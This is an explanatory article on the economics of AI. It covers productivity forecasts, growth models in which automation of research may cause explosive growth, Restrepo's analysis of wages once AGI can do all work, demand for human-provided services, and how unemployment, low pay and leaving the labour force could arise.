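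### Hulten's theorem and where it fails

For small improvements, economists can estimate the productivity gain without knowing σ. According to a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978, total factor productivity (output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital) rises by roughly the share of costs affected times the cost saving. If tasks that make up 20 percent of costs become 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 2 percent.

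The theorem works because a firm that keeps the same mix of tasks saves exactly that amount. The firm could save more by using more of the cheaper tasks, but when prices have barely changed, the old mix is still almost the best one, so the extra saving is tiny.

After a large change in prices, the best mix can be very different. The next table shows how much output rises when a fifth of all tasks become cheaper and workers move to wherever they are most useful:

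| Fall in the tasks' cost | Share times saving | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 percent | 2.1 percent | 2.1 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 13 percent | 15 percent | 20 percent |
| 99 percent | 20 percent | 49 percent | 151 percent | 1,980 percent |
| 100 percent | 20 percent | 56 percent | no limit | no limit |

The theorem uses only the cheap tasks' initial share of spending. When σ is below 1, that share shrinks as their cost falls, so each further percentage cut in cost raises output by less than the one before. When σ is above 1, the share grows and each further cut raises output by more.

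The error in a first-order calculation can be small even for quite large changes. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the MIT Stone Center's online tool for comparing forecasts, includes the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. For that scenario, a first-order calculation with savings measured in logarithms gives a productivity gain of 14.4 percent by 2030, while their full model gives 13.4 percent.

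### One formula, two forecasts

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem to forecast AI's effect over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into the same formula in 2024, when Acemoglu's paper was already in circulation, and arrived at a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center lists the inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
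|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| Average cost saving | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5 percent | 57 percent |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

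The gain is the product of the four inputs, which include the labour share because the cost saving applies only to labour costs. Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that firms will profitably use AI for about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu expects GDP to be about 1 percent higher as a result. That increase is larger than the productivity gain because firms also invest more.

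Most of the gap between the forecasts comes from the first two inputs, which together differ by a factor of 6.5. Bottlenecks account for almost none of it. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs and a σ of 0.5, the exact gain would be 7.7 percent rather than 6.8 percent.

The two papers differ on how much work AI can do and how much of that work firms will automate. Both took their inputs from evidence available in 2024, when AI systems could do much less than they can now. The formula also has no term for new discoveries, so neither forecast would show an acceleration from AI doing research.

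### Slow acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti build a growth model around bottlenecks, which they call weak links. They first use the model to explain past growth. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do:

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

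The baseline is human improvement plus all other sources of productivity growth. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, the capital share averaged 35 percent and the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year. Machines must therefore have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of this growth.

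To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They assume that investment is 20 percent of output, capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, the population grows by 1 percent a year and σ is 0.3. They also assume, based on introspection, that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year.

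They calibrate the model in two ways:

| | AI continues past trends | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine improvement minus human improvement, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | almost 10 percent by 2040 |

Each calibration has three variants: machines eventually do every task, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep 3 percent of tasks permanently. When AI continues past trends, the three variants look the same for about 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than with constant growth. In the computer calibration, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people keep some essential tasks.

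In the variant where the human share only approaches zero, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback from research, F. With past trends, it is

F = (0.5 + 4.13 × k/(1 − k)) / 3

where k is the long-run capital share. A 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive and machines 4.13 percent more productive. The factor k/(1 − k) reflects how much of production machines do and how much extra investment follows. The division by 3 is there because ideas get harder to find: 1 percent more research eventually raises the stock of ideas by only a third of a percent.

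Growth settles at F/(1 − F) times population growth if F is below 1, and explodes if F is above 1. Jones and Tonetti report a k of 0.36 and an F of 0.95, which gives growth of 19 percent a year in the very distant future. But their formula for k is 1/(μ(1 − σ)), where μ describes how quickly machines' advantage fades towards the last tasks. With their listed μ of 3.46, k is 0.41 and F is about 1.1, so growth would explode. The very long-run results for this calibration are therefore fragile. In the computer calibration, F is about 2 and growth explodes in any case.

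The slow start depends on different evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and judge when firms automated them. In private business, the estimated automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. The results have also changed between drafts. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, output in 2060 was 19 percent above trend. In the computer calibration, projected growth for 2040 rose from almost 10 percent in the March draft to 13 percent in the version Jones presented in May.

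### When AI also automates research

Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy. If AI can automate research first, growth may accelerate much sooner.

Suppose AI does all software research, and doubling AI's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. If each doubling also makes the next one 1.4 times as hard, each takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into three and a half years. If each doubling instead makes the next one four times as hard, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down.

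Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) showed that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. They also stressed that growth may instead be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes that growth would rise dramatically if machines could build more machines without people, even if people still did the research.

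*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors. Better software speeds up research in other fields, whose discoveries in turn speed up software research. Higher output also funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years.

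The output ceiling applies to research too. If people must still do a tenth of research tasks and σ is 0.5, research effort can rise at most 100-fold, however many AI researchers there are. With Jones and Tonetti's assumption about how fast ideas get harder to find, that would eventually multiply the stock of ideas by 4.6, a large gain but not explosive growth. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, physical tasks limit research, and faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. They consider this a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

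Some inputs may stay scarce even inside an AI laboratory. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points to training data and computing power for experiments. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds development time for each new system, and shows that rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplifying progress.

More AI researchers may also be a poor substitute for better ones. In the standard research model, enough first-year computer science students would outperform Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this implausible and distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets AI do more research with the same compute on tasks it can already do, from greater capability, which lets it do more of the tasks. If the tasks AI can't do create a bottleneck, greater efficiency can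 only bring research closer to the limit they set. Greater capability raises that limit.

### The assumption that divides the two sides

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) is only partly right to attribute much of the disagreement to economists' belief in weak links. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti's own model also produces an explosion once machines take over the last essential tasks. The two sides also share authors, since Jones helped write the 2019 paper on explosive growth and Korinek worked on both the 2026 scenarios and the explosion model.

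The models differ mainly in the assumed speed at which the share of tasks that require people falls towards zero, especially in research. Jones and Tonetti start from the historical pace, at which firms automate 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, the human share would take about 41 years to halve. If AI raised the pace to 20 percent a year, it would take about three years.

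Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring a renovated building, for at least several decades. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at every such task that growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The blogger argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. But a σ below 1 still limits output if machines can't expand some other input, such as land or energy, and nothing can replace it. The blogger does expect energy to become a constraint.

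### What each side implies for wages

Faster growth can come with higher or lower wages, depending on whether people or machines do the bottleneck tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks, the labour share eventually rises to 100 percent. Wages are far higher than today but grow by only 0.5 percent a year. If the human share of tasks only approaches zero, the labour share stays above 60 percent and wages roughly keep pace with output. If machines take over every task, the labour share falls to zero and the wage depends on the cost of having a machine do the same work.

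An explosion that starts in research could raise wages for a time. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI automates only 5 percent of tasks outside software research. As long as people do most of the remaining work and the labour share does not fall, the wage identity implies that wages rise with output. Wages would fall behind output once the same progress let machines take over production as well.

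Jones applies the same reasoning to single occupations. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones suggests that automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise pay, but that Uber drivers' wages would fall if AI took over all their tasks.

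## What human work is worth once computers can do all of it

When AI can do every task in an occupation, workers in that occupation compete with machines on price. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what people would earn if this happened in every occupation. They would still have work and positive wages, because each hour of human work frees computers to do something else. But wages would no longer grow as fast as output, and the labour share would fall towards zero.

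### The two premises

Restrepo first assumes that AGI exists. Some finite amount of compute, however large, can then replace a person in each type of work. This makes it possible to automate all work, but not always worthwhile. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy and the machines that computers control as part of compute.

The other assumption is that compute grows without limit. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ by 2023, and that the total could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. The model leaves out who builds the computers and why building them is profitable.

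### An economy of bread and wine

Suppose a meal consists of one loaf of bread and one bottle of wine and sells for $30. Each of ten workers can make one loaf or one bottle a day. Computers need 1 unit of compute to make a loaf and 2 units to make a bottle. A meal made by computers therefore takes 3 units, so each unit produces $10 of output. A worker who makes a bottle saves 2 units of compute and so earns $20 a day.

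| Units of compute | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output lost if half the workers quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150 | $15 | 100 percent | 50 percent |
| 100 | $1,200 | $20 | 17 percent | 8 percent |
| 1,000 | $10,200 | $20 | 2 percent | 1 percent |
| 10,000 | $100,200 | $20 | 0.2 percent | 0.1 percent |

With 100 units of compute, the workers make 10 bottles, while computers make 40 loaves and another 30 bottles. As compute grows from 100 to 10,000 units, output rises more than 80-fold but the wage stays at $20. The last column explains Restrepo's title. If half the workers quit, output would fall by half in an economy without computers, but would barely fall in one with 10,000 units of compute.

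The same result holds for any number of tasks and any way of combining them, as long as returns to scale are constant and computers do part of every task. Suppose it takes α units of compute to replace one worker in a given task. Restrepo's proof then has three steps:

1. Count the worker as α units of compute. Replacing the worker with that much compute would leave the amount of the task unchanged.
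2. The economy now has a single pool of compute to divide among tasks. With constant returns, doubling the pool doubles output, so output equals the pool times a constant, A.
3. The pool is largest when each worker does whichever task has the highest α among those the worker can do.

Restrepo calls this highest α the worker's compute-equivalent units. Writing it as c, with Q units of compute and H workers of one skill, output and the wage are

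Y = A × (Q + cH)  and  w = A × c

If there are several skills, each adds its own term cH. Before AGI, more compute can make workers more valuable, but in this formula labour and compute are added together, so extra compute does not raise a worker's value.

The wage depends on how hard a worker is to replicate compared with everything else. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for both bread and wine, a unit of compute yields $20 and a worker saves 1 unit, so the wage is still $20. If the algorithms halve only the compute needed for wine, the wage drops to $15, which is what workers earned without computers. Complete automation had the same effect in the small task economy, where machines did every task equally well.

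A constant wage also requires constant technology. Restrepo extends the model to let computers do research, which raises technology, A. Output growth then equals compute growth times (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 3, as Jones and Tonetti assume, compute growth of 30 percent a year raises technology by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent. Because the wage is A times c, it would also grow by 10 percent a year, but the labour share would still go to zero.

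### Why comparative advantage does not reserve tasks for people

According to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, two trading partners gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. People in the example are relatively good at making wine, so it might seem that computers should bake all the bread and people should make the wine.

But 10 workers can make only 10 bottles of wine, which limits the economy to 10 meals worth $300 however much bread there is. With 100 units of compute, the economy produces four times as much if computers make wine too. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods requires only one country to specialise. If the other country is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

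Comparative advantage still determines which work people do. They all make wine because a worker who baked bread would save only 1 unit of compute and earn $10, less than they would earn making wine. But comparative advantage doesn't keep computers out of winemaking.

If only people did a bottleneck task, its supply would be limited, so by the definition of a bottleneck its price would have to rise without limit as output grew. The cost of doing the task with compute has a ceiling, so the price would eventually exceed that cost and firms would automate the task.

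### Supplementary work

Restrepo calls work supplementary if output can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Possible examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of academic economists.

Suppose it takes 3 units of compute, worth $30 in total, to replicate a musician's daily work. If musicians earn $25 a day, computers are more useful elsewhere and people keep making the music. If their pay rose above $30, firms would start using computers instead. Supplementary work can therefore offer stable jobs, but its pay cannot rise above the cost of automating it.

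Restrepo raises the possibility that much of today's work is of this kind and "may never be automated". The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, turned that possibility into a prediction.

In the constant-elasticity production function that most of these models use, no task is supplementary, even when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1. When the amount of a task is fixed, its price rises in proportion to output raised to the power 1/σ. With σ at 2, a 100-fold rise in output makes the task ten times as expensive, so firms eventually automate it. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, suggest a looser definition, in which supplementary tasks are those with an elasticity above 1.

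Work is supplementary only if there is a limit to what people will pay for a little more of it, however rich they become. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) construct a production function in which every task has such a limit. The economy there can grow without limit by expanding any one task, so even AI that could do only some kinds of work could sustain growth. Their paper is a commentary on Restrepo's, and the San Francisco Fed posted it in May 2026.

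### Smooth and jagged transitions

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to this economy. On one, AI can already do the work but compute is too scarce to make automation worthwhile. On the other, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone develops an algorithm for it.

In the bread-and-wine economy, the wage starts at $15 and ends at $20 on both paths. If the algorithms for both products exist from the start and compute accumulates gradually, the wage never falls. It rises in a single step because a meal uses bread and wine in fixed proportions, but it would rise gradually if people could substitute some bread for wine.

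Now suppose there are 100 units of compute, but computers can only bake bread, so all ten workers make wine. Bread is so plentiful that it is free, and the full $30 for each meal goes to the worker who made the wine. When someone invents an algorithm for making wine, output rises from $300 to $1,200 and the wage falls from $30 to $20.

Restrepo proves more general versions of both results, assuming that all work is a bottleneck and that more of one kind of work raises the value of the others. When compute is scarce, firms automate a group of workers' tasks in order, starting with those that need the least compute. As firms automate a task, workers leave it gradually and their wage falls with the price of compute. Their wage recovers once they have all moved to other tasks. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

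When algorithms are the constraint on automation, employment in a newly automated task drops immediately, and the wages of those workers can jump up or down. Total wages can also fall. A group's pay always falls when its last remaining task is automated, because its members have no unautomated task to move to and lose the premium they earned for being irreplaceable.

The price of compute can help indicate which path an economy is on. It falls steadily on the smooth path but can jump on the jagged one, as in the example, where it goes from zero to $10. In a June 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips had come out since. That fits the jagged path, in which new abilities create new uses for the same computers. A real transition would probably combine the two paths because, as Thompson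 and his co-authors point out, some tasks need far more compute than others and some still lack a workable algorithm.

### Whether workers as a group can lose

Restrepo also claims that total wages never fall below their pre-transition level at any point in the transition, so workers as a group cannot lose from AGI. The argument uses a hypothetical "no-AGI zone", where a representative group of workers produces everything the old way. In the example, workers in the zone would earn $15 each. If the wage outside were $12, moving people into the zone would raise the economy's total output. But competitive markets already produce as much as possible, so the wage outside cannot be below $15.

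This argument requires competitive markets and constant returns to scale. Labour and compute must also be the only scarce inputs, since otherwise the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for another input. The claim covers only the total, so some groups of workers can lose a great deal.

The starting point matters even more. In *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on the paper, Restrepo states explicitly that the comparison is with an economy that has no compute at all. Today's workers already use many machines, which have raised their wages. In the example, the wage is $15 without computers, $30 when computers can only bake, and $20 after AGI. Restrepo's claim is true because $20 is more than $15, but workers' pay falls by a third, from $30 to $20, when AGI arrives.

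These workers could not get their $30 back by setting up a zone with the earlier technology. Each of them would need 1 unit of compute to bake a loaf for every bottle. That unit was free when computers could only bake, but it now costs $10 because computers can also make wine. The zone would produce $30 per worker and pay $10 of it for compute, leaving each worker the same $20 they earn outside.

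Thompson and colleagues also think it is unclear whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's finding that wages have tended to fall when automation took over an occupation's most expert tasks. They also warn that owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop workers from receiving their marginal product. Lichtenberg repeated Restrepo's reassurance, including the no-AGI zone, without mentioning that Restrepo's comparison is with an economy without computers.

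### Scarce land and energy

Suppose each meal also needs a plot of land and there are 40 plots. With 100 units of compute, the economy makes 40 meals and uses all the land. More compute or labour cannot raise output, so the price of compute and the wage both fall to zero, and landowners receive the full $1,200. A no-AGI zone would not help workers, because the ten workers in it could make five meals worth $150 but would have to pay all of it in rent for five plots.

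Restrepo accepts that the argument fails in this case and gives two replies. The first is that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, which limits how far wages could fall. The second is that even without that expansion, wages and land rents together would be higher than before AGI, rising from $150 to $1,200 in the example. The second reply works for people as a group because, as Restrepo puts it, "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but it does not help a worker who owns no land.

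Benzell and Fradkin find the no-AGI zone unconvincing because they expect a powerful AI economy to use up resources that people would need to produce anything for themselves. Benzell adds that investors might stop paying for the equipment and training that make people productive, because investing in AI would earn more. Restrepo's model leaves out this shift in investment because compute is its only form of capital.

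### How far away the limit is

Restrepo's results describe an economy with almost unlimited compute. For scale, the paper cites estimates that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Lichtenberg mistakenly gives the higher figure for all human brains combined, which makes that level of compute look much closer than it is.

By these estimates, all the world's computers in 2023 matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. If replacing a worker took as much compute as a brain, the labour share could still be as high as half at that point, and would take about seven more years to fall to 1 percent. These timelines are only illustrative, because AI may need much more or much less compute than a brain for the same work.

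Fradkin doubts that we can learn much from limit results about even the next hundred years. Benzell thinks there is a more than 90 percent chance that the labour share will fall very far, perhaps to 5–20 percent, within a century of AGI, but a less than 10 percent chance that it will fall below 1 percent. Many kinds of hard-to-automate work could still earn a substantial share of income in the meantime.

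Compute may also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Chips for AI have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have contributed more than better hardware. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware provided a 45-fold gain.

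A computer that can do a task may still cost too much to use. Thompson and his co-authors cite a 2024 study of visual tasks that computers could already do, such as inspecting products. It found that employing people would still make sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They conclude that the transition may matter much more than the end state, and that economists should model how much compute firms choose to build instead of taking its growth as given.

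### Whether buyers will pay for people

Restrepo's first premise would be false if buyers insisted that a person provide some services. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that such work could support many jobs. As AI makes goods cheap, people become richer, and the mix of things they buy changes. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and the rest to changes in relative prices.

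Imas expects much of the new spending to go to what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of its value. One reason is that people want things others cannot have, and this desire is hard to satisfy with products that AI can copy. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, a human-made art print gained 44 percent in value when it was the only copy, while an AI-made print gained 21 percent. The sector also includes teaching, nursing, childcare and hospitality. Imas estimates that such services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He accepts that the labour share may fall but does not think it will go to zero.

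Even a mild preference for human services could be enough in principle. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell, gives an example in which machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

The amount of human services stays at 1 while K, the amount of machine-made goods per person, grows. People spend 9 percent of their income on human services when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. By then, people have so many machine-made goods that each doubling of the quantity cuts the goods' price by far more than half.

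Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is always available, and doubts that many people would insist on a human. He also thinks parents wouldn't keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor for the sake of human warmth. On this view, the human touch makes a worker more expensive to replace, but the cost is still finite. If replacing a therapist took 50 units of compute at $10 each, the therapist could earn at most $500.

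Sport is a harder case, because people watch it to see other people compete. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete. Restrepo replies in the slides that athletes and artists compete with AI-made entertainment and that their value depends on culture. His example is that Tom Brady, the American football star, would have been poor in Colombia. Even if everyone valued some art form infinitely, only a few people would earn growing wages from it. This is a good argument about stars, but it does not apply to nursing or teaching, where millions of people could do the work.

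Experimental evidence on whether buyers care who made a product is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games with help from an AI coding agent, and an AI designed other games on its own. Buyers bid real money to play. On average, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed each game, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their payment made no difference either.

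This result is evidence against labelling digital products as human-made. It is weaker evidence about personal services, because buyers played each game for only about a minute and never met the designer. An AI had also written the code for every game, so the experiment tested whether buyers prefer human design rather than human company. Conlon and Schwardmann note that familiarity between producers and buyers might have a stronger effect than a label.

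Trammell doubts that people will get enough of other goods and spend the rest of their income on human services, which could keep the labour share high. In his example, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, inventors came up with cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. AI could invent new goods much faster. Human services also take time to enjoy, and that time becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve, so even a free concert would attract few people if they had something much better to do.

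Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to settle the question, because nobody has measured how much more buyers would pay to keep a person doing each kind of work. Patel pointed out that such data could not cover goods AI has yet to invent.

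## Unemployment, low pay and leaving the labour force

People who worry that AI will leave "no jobs" may mean that workers will search and find nothing, that they will work for very little, or that they will stop looking. Models with flexible wages, like those described so far, can produce very low pay and withdrawal from the labour force, but not lasting unemployment. To produce unemployment that isn't caused by weak spending, a modeller has to add search friction, wages that adjust slowly, or a wage floor.

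### What the unemployment rate leaves out

In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), people count as employed if they did any paid work at all in the survey week. They count as unemployed if they had no work, were available for it and had actively looked in the past four weeks, with an exception for those on temporary layoff. All other people aged 16 or over are outside the labour force. The figures for October 2026 were:

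| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Employed | 163.6 million |
| – part time, but wanting full-time work | 4.8 million |
| Unemployed | 7.1 million |
| Outside the labour force | 105.0 million |
| – wanting a job | 6.0 million |
| – no longer looking because they think there are no jobs for them | 448,000 |

Unemployed people made up 4.1 percent of the labour force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed. If half of them had stopped looking for work, the unemployment rate would have been 2.1 percent, although nobody would have found a job. The share of the population in work would have stayed at 59.3 percent, so it is a better measure when people leave the labour force. Neither figure shows low pay, because someone who works a few hours for a tiny wage counts as employed.

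### Why flexible wages prevent lasting unemployment

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, explain that if wages can fall, surplus workers push them down. This makes it cheaper to create jobs, until firms want to hire everyone who still wants to work. In the small task economy, everyone still had work after the wage collapsed. Many predictions of mass unemployment instead rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work.

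Whether people want to work at the lower wage depends on what else they have to live on. Korinek and Juelfs describe a worker who needs an income of c₀ to survive, could earn w by working all the time, and receives T from capital or benefits. If w + T is below c₀, the worker cannot survive. If T is above c₀, the worker stops working once w falls to the reservation wage:

reservation wage = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

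Here v′(1) is the value of the first bit of leisure the worker would give up, and u′ is the value of a little more consumption. People with more income from other sources value extra consumption less, so their reservation wage is higher.

The next table applies this rule with invented numbers. Survival costs $10,000 a year, and utility is logarithmic, which makes the reservation wage equal to T − c₀. The table shows how much of their available time people choose to work:

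| Earnings from working all the time | No other income | $20,000 of other income | $40,000 of other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 58 percent | 42 percent | 25 percent |
| $30,000 | 67 percent | 33 percent | 0 |
| $12,000 | 92 percent | 8 percent | 0 |
| $8,000 | cannot survive | 0 | 0 |

Nobody in the table is unemployed, because everyone works as much as they want at the going wage. As the wage falls, people with no other income work longer hours, while people with other income work less and eventually stop. The same fall in wages could therefore lead to long hours at poverty pay in one country and mass early retirement in another.

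Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant when the market wage is below the cost of subsistence. This can happen even if some work still requires people. If an economy needed only a few workers to switch on its machines each morning, one more worker would add almost nothing to output, and competition would drive everyone's wage down.

They also calculate how long it might take for labour to become redundant. If it costs $1 billion to replace a worker in the hardest job with a machine, that cost halves every two years, and subsistence costs $1,000, machines become cheaper than subsistence after 40 years. This assumes that costs keep halving for four decades. The cost of living could fall too, and labour becomes redundant only if wages fall faster.

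### Job search and the flow formula

Search friction is the time and difficulty of matching unemployed workers with vacancies. Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides developed the standard theory and shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for it. In its simplest form, a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one. The unemployment rate u is steady when the two flows are equal:

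s(1 − u) = fu, so u = s/(s + f)

If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 24 percent of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.24), or 4 percent. In a labour force of 1,000 people, 960 then have work and 40 do not, and each month about 10 people lose a job and about 10 find one.

Either halving the job-finding rate or doubling the rate of job loss raises unemployment to 7.7 percent. Halving the finding rate lengthens the average spell without work from about four months to eight. If job loss doubles instead, twice as many people lose their jobs, but they find new ones as quickly as before.

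A single wave of layoffs does not cause lasting unemployment in this model. If 5 percent of workers lost their jobs in one month, unemployment would rise from 4 to 8.8 percent, then fall almost back to 4 percent within a year. To keep unemployment at 20 percent, 6 percent of workers would have to lose their jobs every month, or the monthly job-finding rate would have to drop from 24 to 4 percent. A long collapse in hiring is easier to imagine than sustained layoffs on that scale.

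### Vacancies and slow wages

The finding rate depends on how many vacancies there are. Economists usually describe this with a matching function:

M = A · U^α · V^(1−α)

M is the number of matches, U the number of unemployed people, V the number of vacancies and A the efficiency of matching. The job-finding rate is M/U. If α is 0.5, the job-finding rate halves when vacancies per unemployed person fall by three quarters.

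Firms keep posting vacancies until the cost of a vacancy equals the chance of filling it times the profit from a new worker. Suppose a worker brings in $100 a day and earns $90, and competition from AI lowers the value of the work to $95. If the wage stays at $90, the firm's profit falls from $10 to $5. With α at 0.5, the job-finding rate also halves, and unemployment rises from 4 to 7.7 percent. If the wage also falls by 5 percent, to $85.50, profit falls only to $9.50 and unemployment rises to 4.2 percent.

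When wages adjust slowly, which economists call wage rigidity, a small fall in the value of work can cause a large rise in unemployment, but only until wages catch up. The rise is smaller if the firm's initial profit is larger. If the worker had earned $70 instead of $90, the same $5 loss with a fixed wage would have raised unemployment to only 4.8 percent.

### Floors under wages

If wages cannot fall below some level, unemployment can be permanent, even without search friction. Suppose the small task economy with 16 units of capital introduces a minimum wage of 4:

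| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage without a minimum | Unemployment with a minimum wage of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 6.25 | 0 |
| 90 percent | 2.72 | 21 percent |
| 95 percent | 1 | 60 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 | 92 percent |
| 100 percent | 1 | 100 percent |

At 90 percent automation, the minimum wage raises the pay of those who keep their jobs by almost half. At 100 percent, firms hire nobody, because a machine can do anything a person can and costs 1. Output is then only 6 percent lower than if everyone worked. The lost income would be a severe problem for workers who own no capital, but the economy could afford to replace it.

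Unlike a minimum wage, benefits raise the lowest wage that people will accept, so people who turn down worse-paid work have chosen not to take it. Statistics count them as unemployed only if they keep looking for work, for example because the benefit requires it. Subsistence sets another floor, because people cannot keep working for less than it costs to stay alive. When wages fall below that level, Korinek and Juelfs see a choice between mass misery and providing a basic income.

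### AI systems that apply for jobs

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for the same vacancies as people. The model has 300 human workers and 25 firms, each starting with 8 positions. People find openings through the matching function and make roughly one application per period. From period 40, AI systems also apply, each to five firms per period.

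Firms hire the cheapest applicant, whether a person or an AI system, that is good enough, and choose the person if there is a tie. They add positions when this looks profitable. They dismiss a person if an AI system could do the job and 12 periods of savings would cover the cost of firing. Wages are fixed throughout.

Fofanah ran each version of the simulation 30 times and compared each run with one that had the same random draws but no AI:

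| Cost of AI relative to the human wage | Rise in unemployment, in percentage points | People dismissed per run | Total positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 4.1 | 22 | 312 |
| 80 percent | 7.0 | 22 | 297 |
| 90 percent | 7.5 | 0 | 290 |
| 100 percent | 9.2 | 0 | 277 |

Unemployment rises most when AI costs as much as people, even though firms then dismiss nobody. Cheap AI leads firms to expand, and people get some of the new positions. At equal cost, firms expand less, but AI systems still take 38 percent of all jobs because they apply every period, accept any pay and avoid the screening errors that lead firms to reject some qualified people. In the flow formula, the job-finding rate falls while the rate of job loss does not rise.

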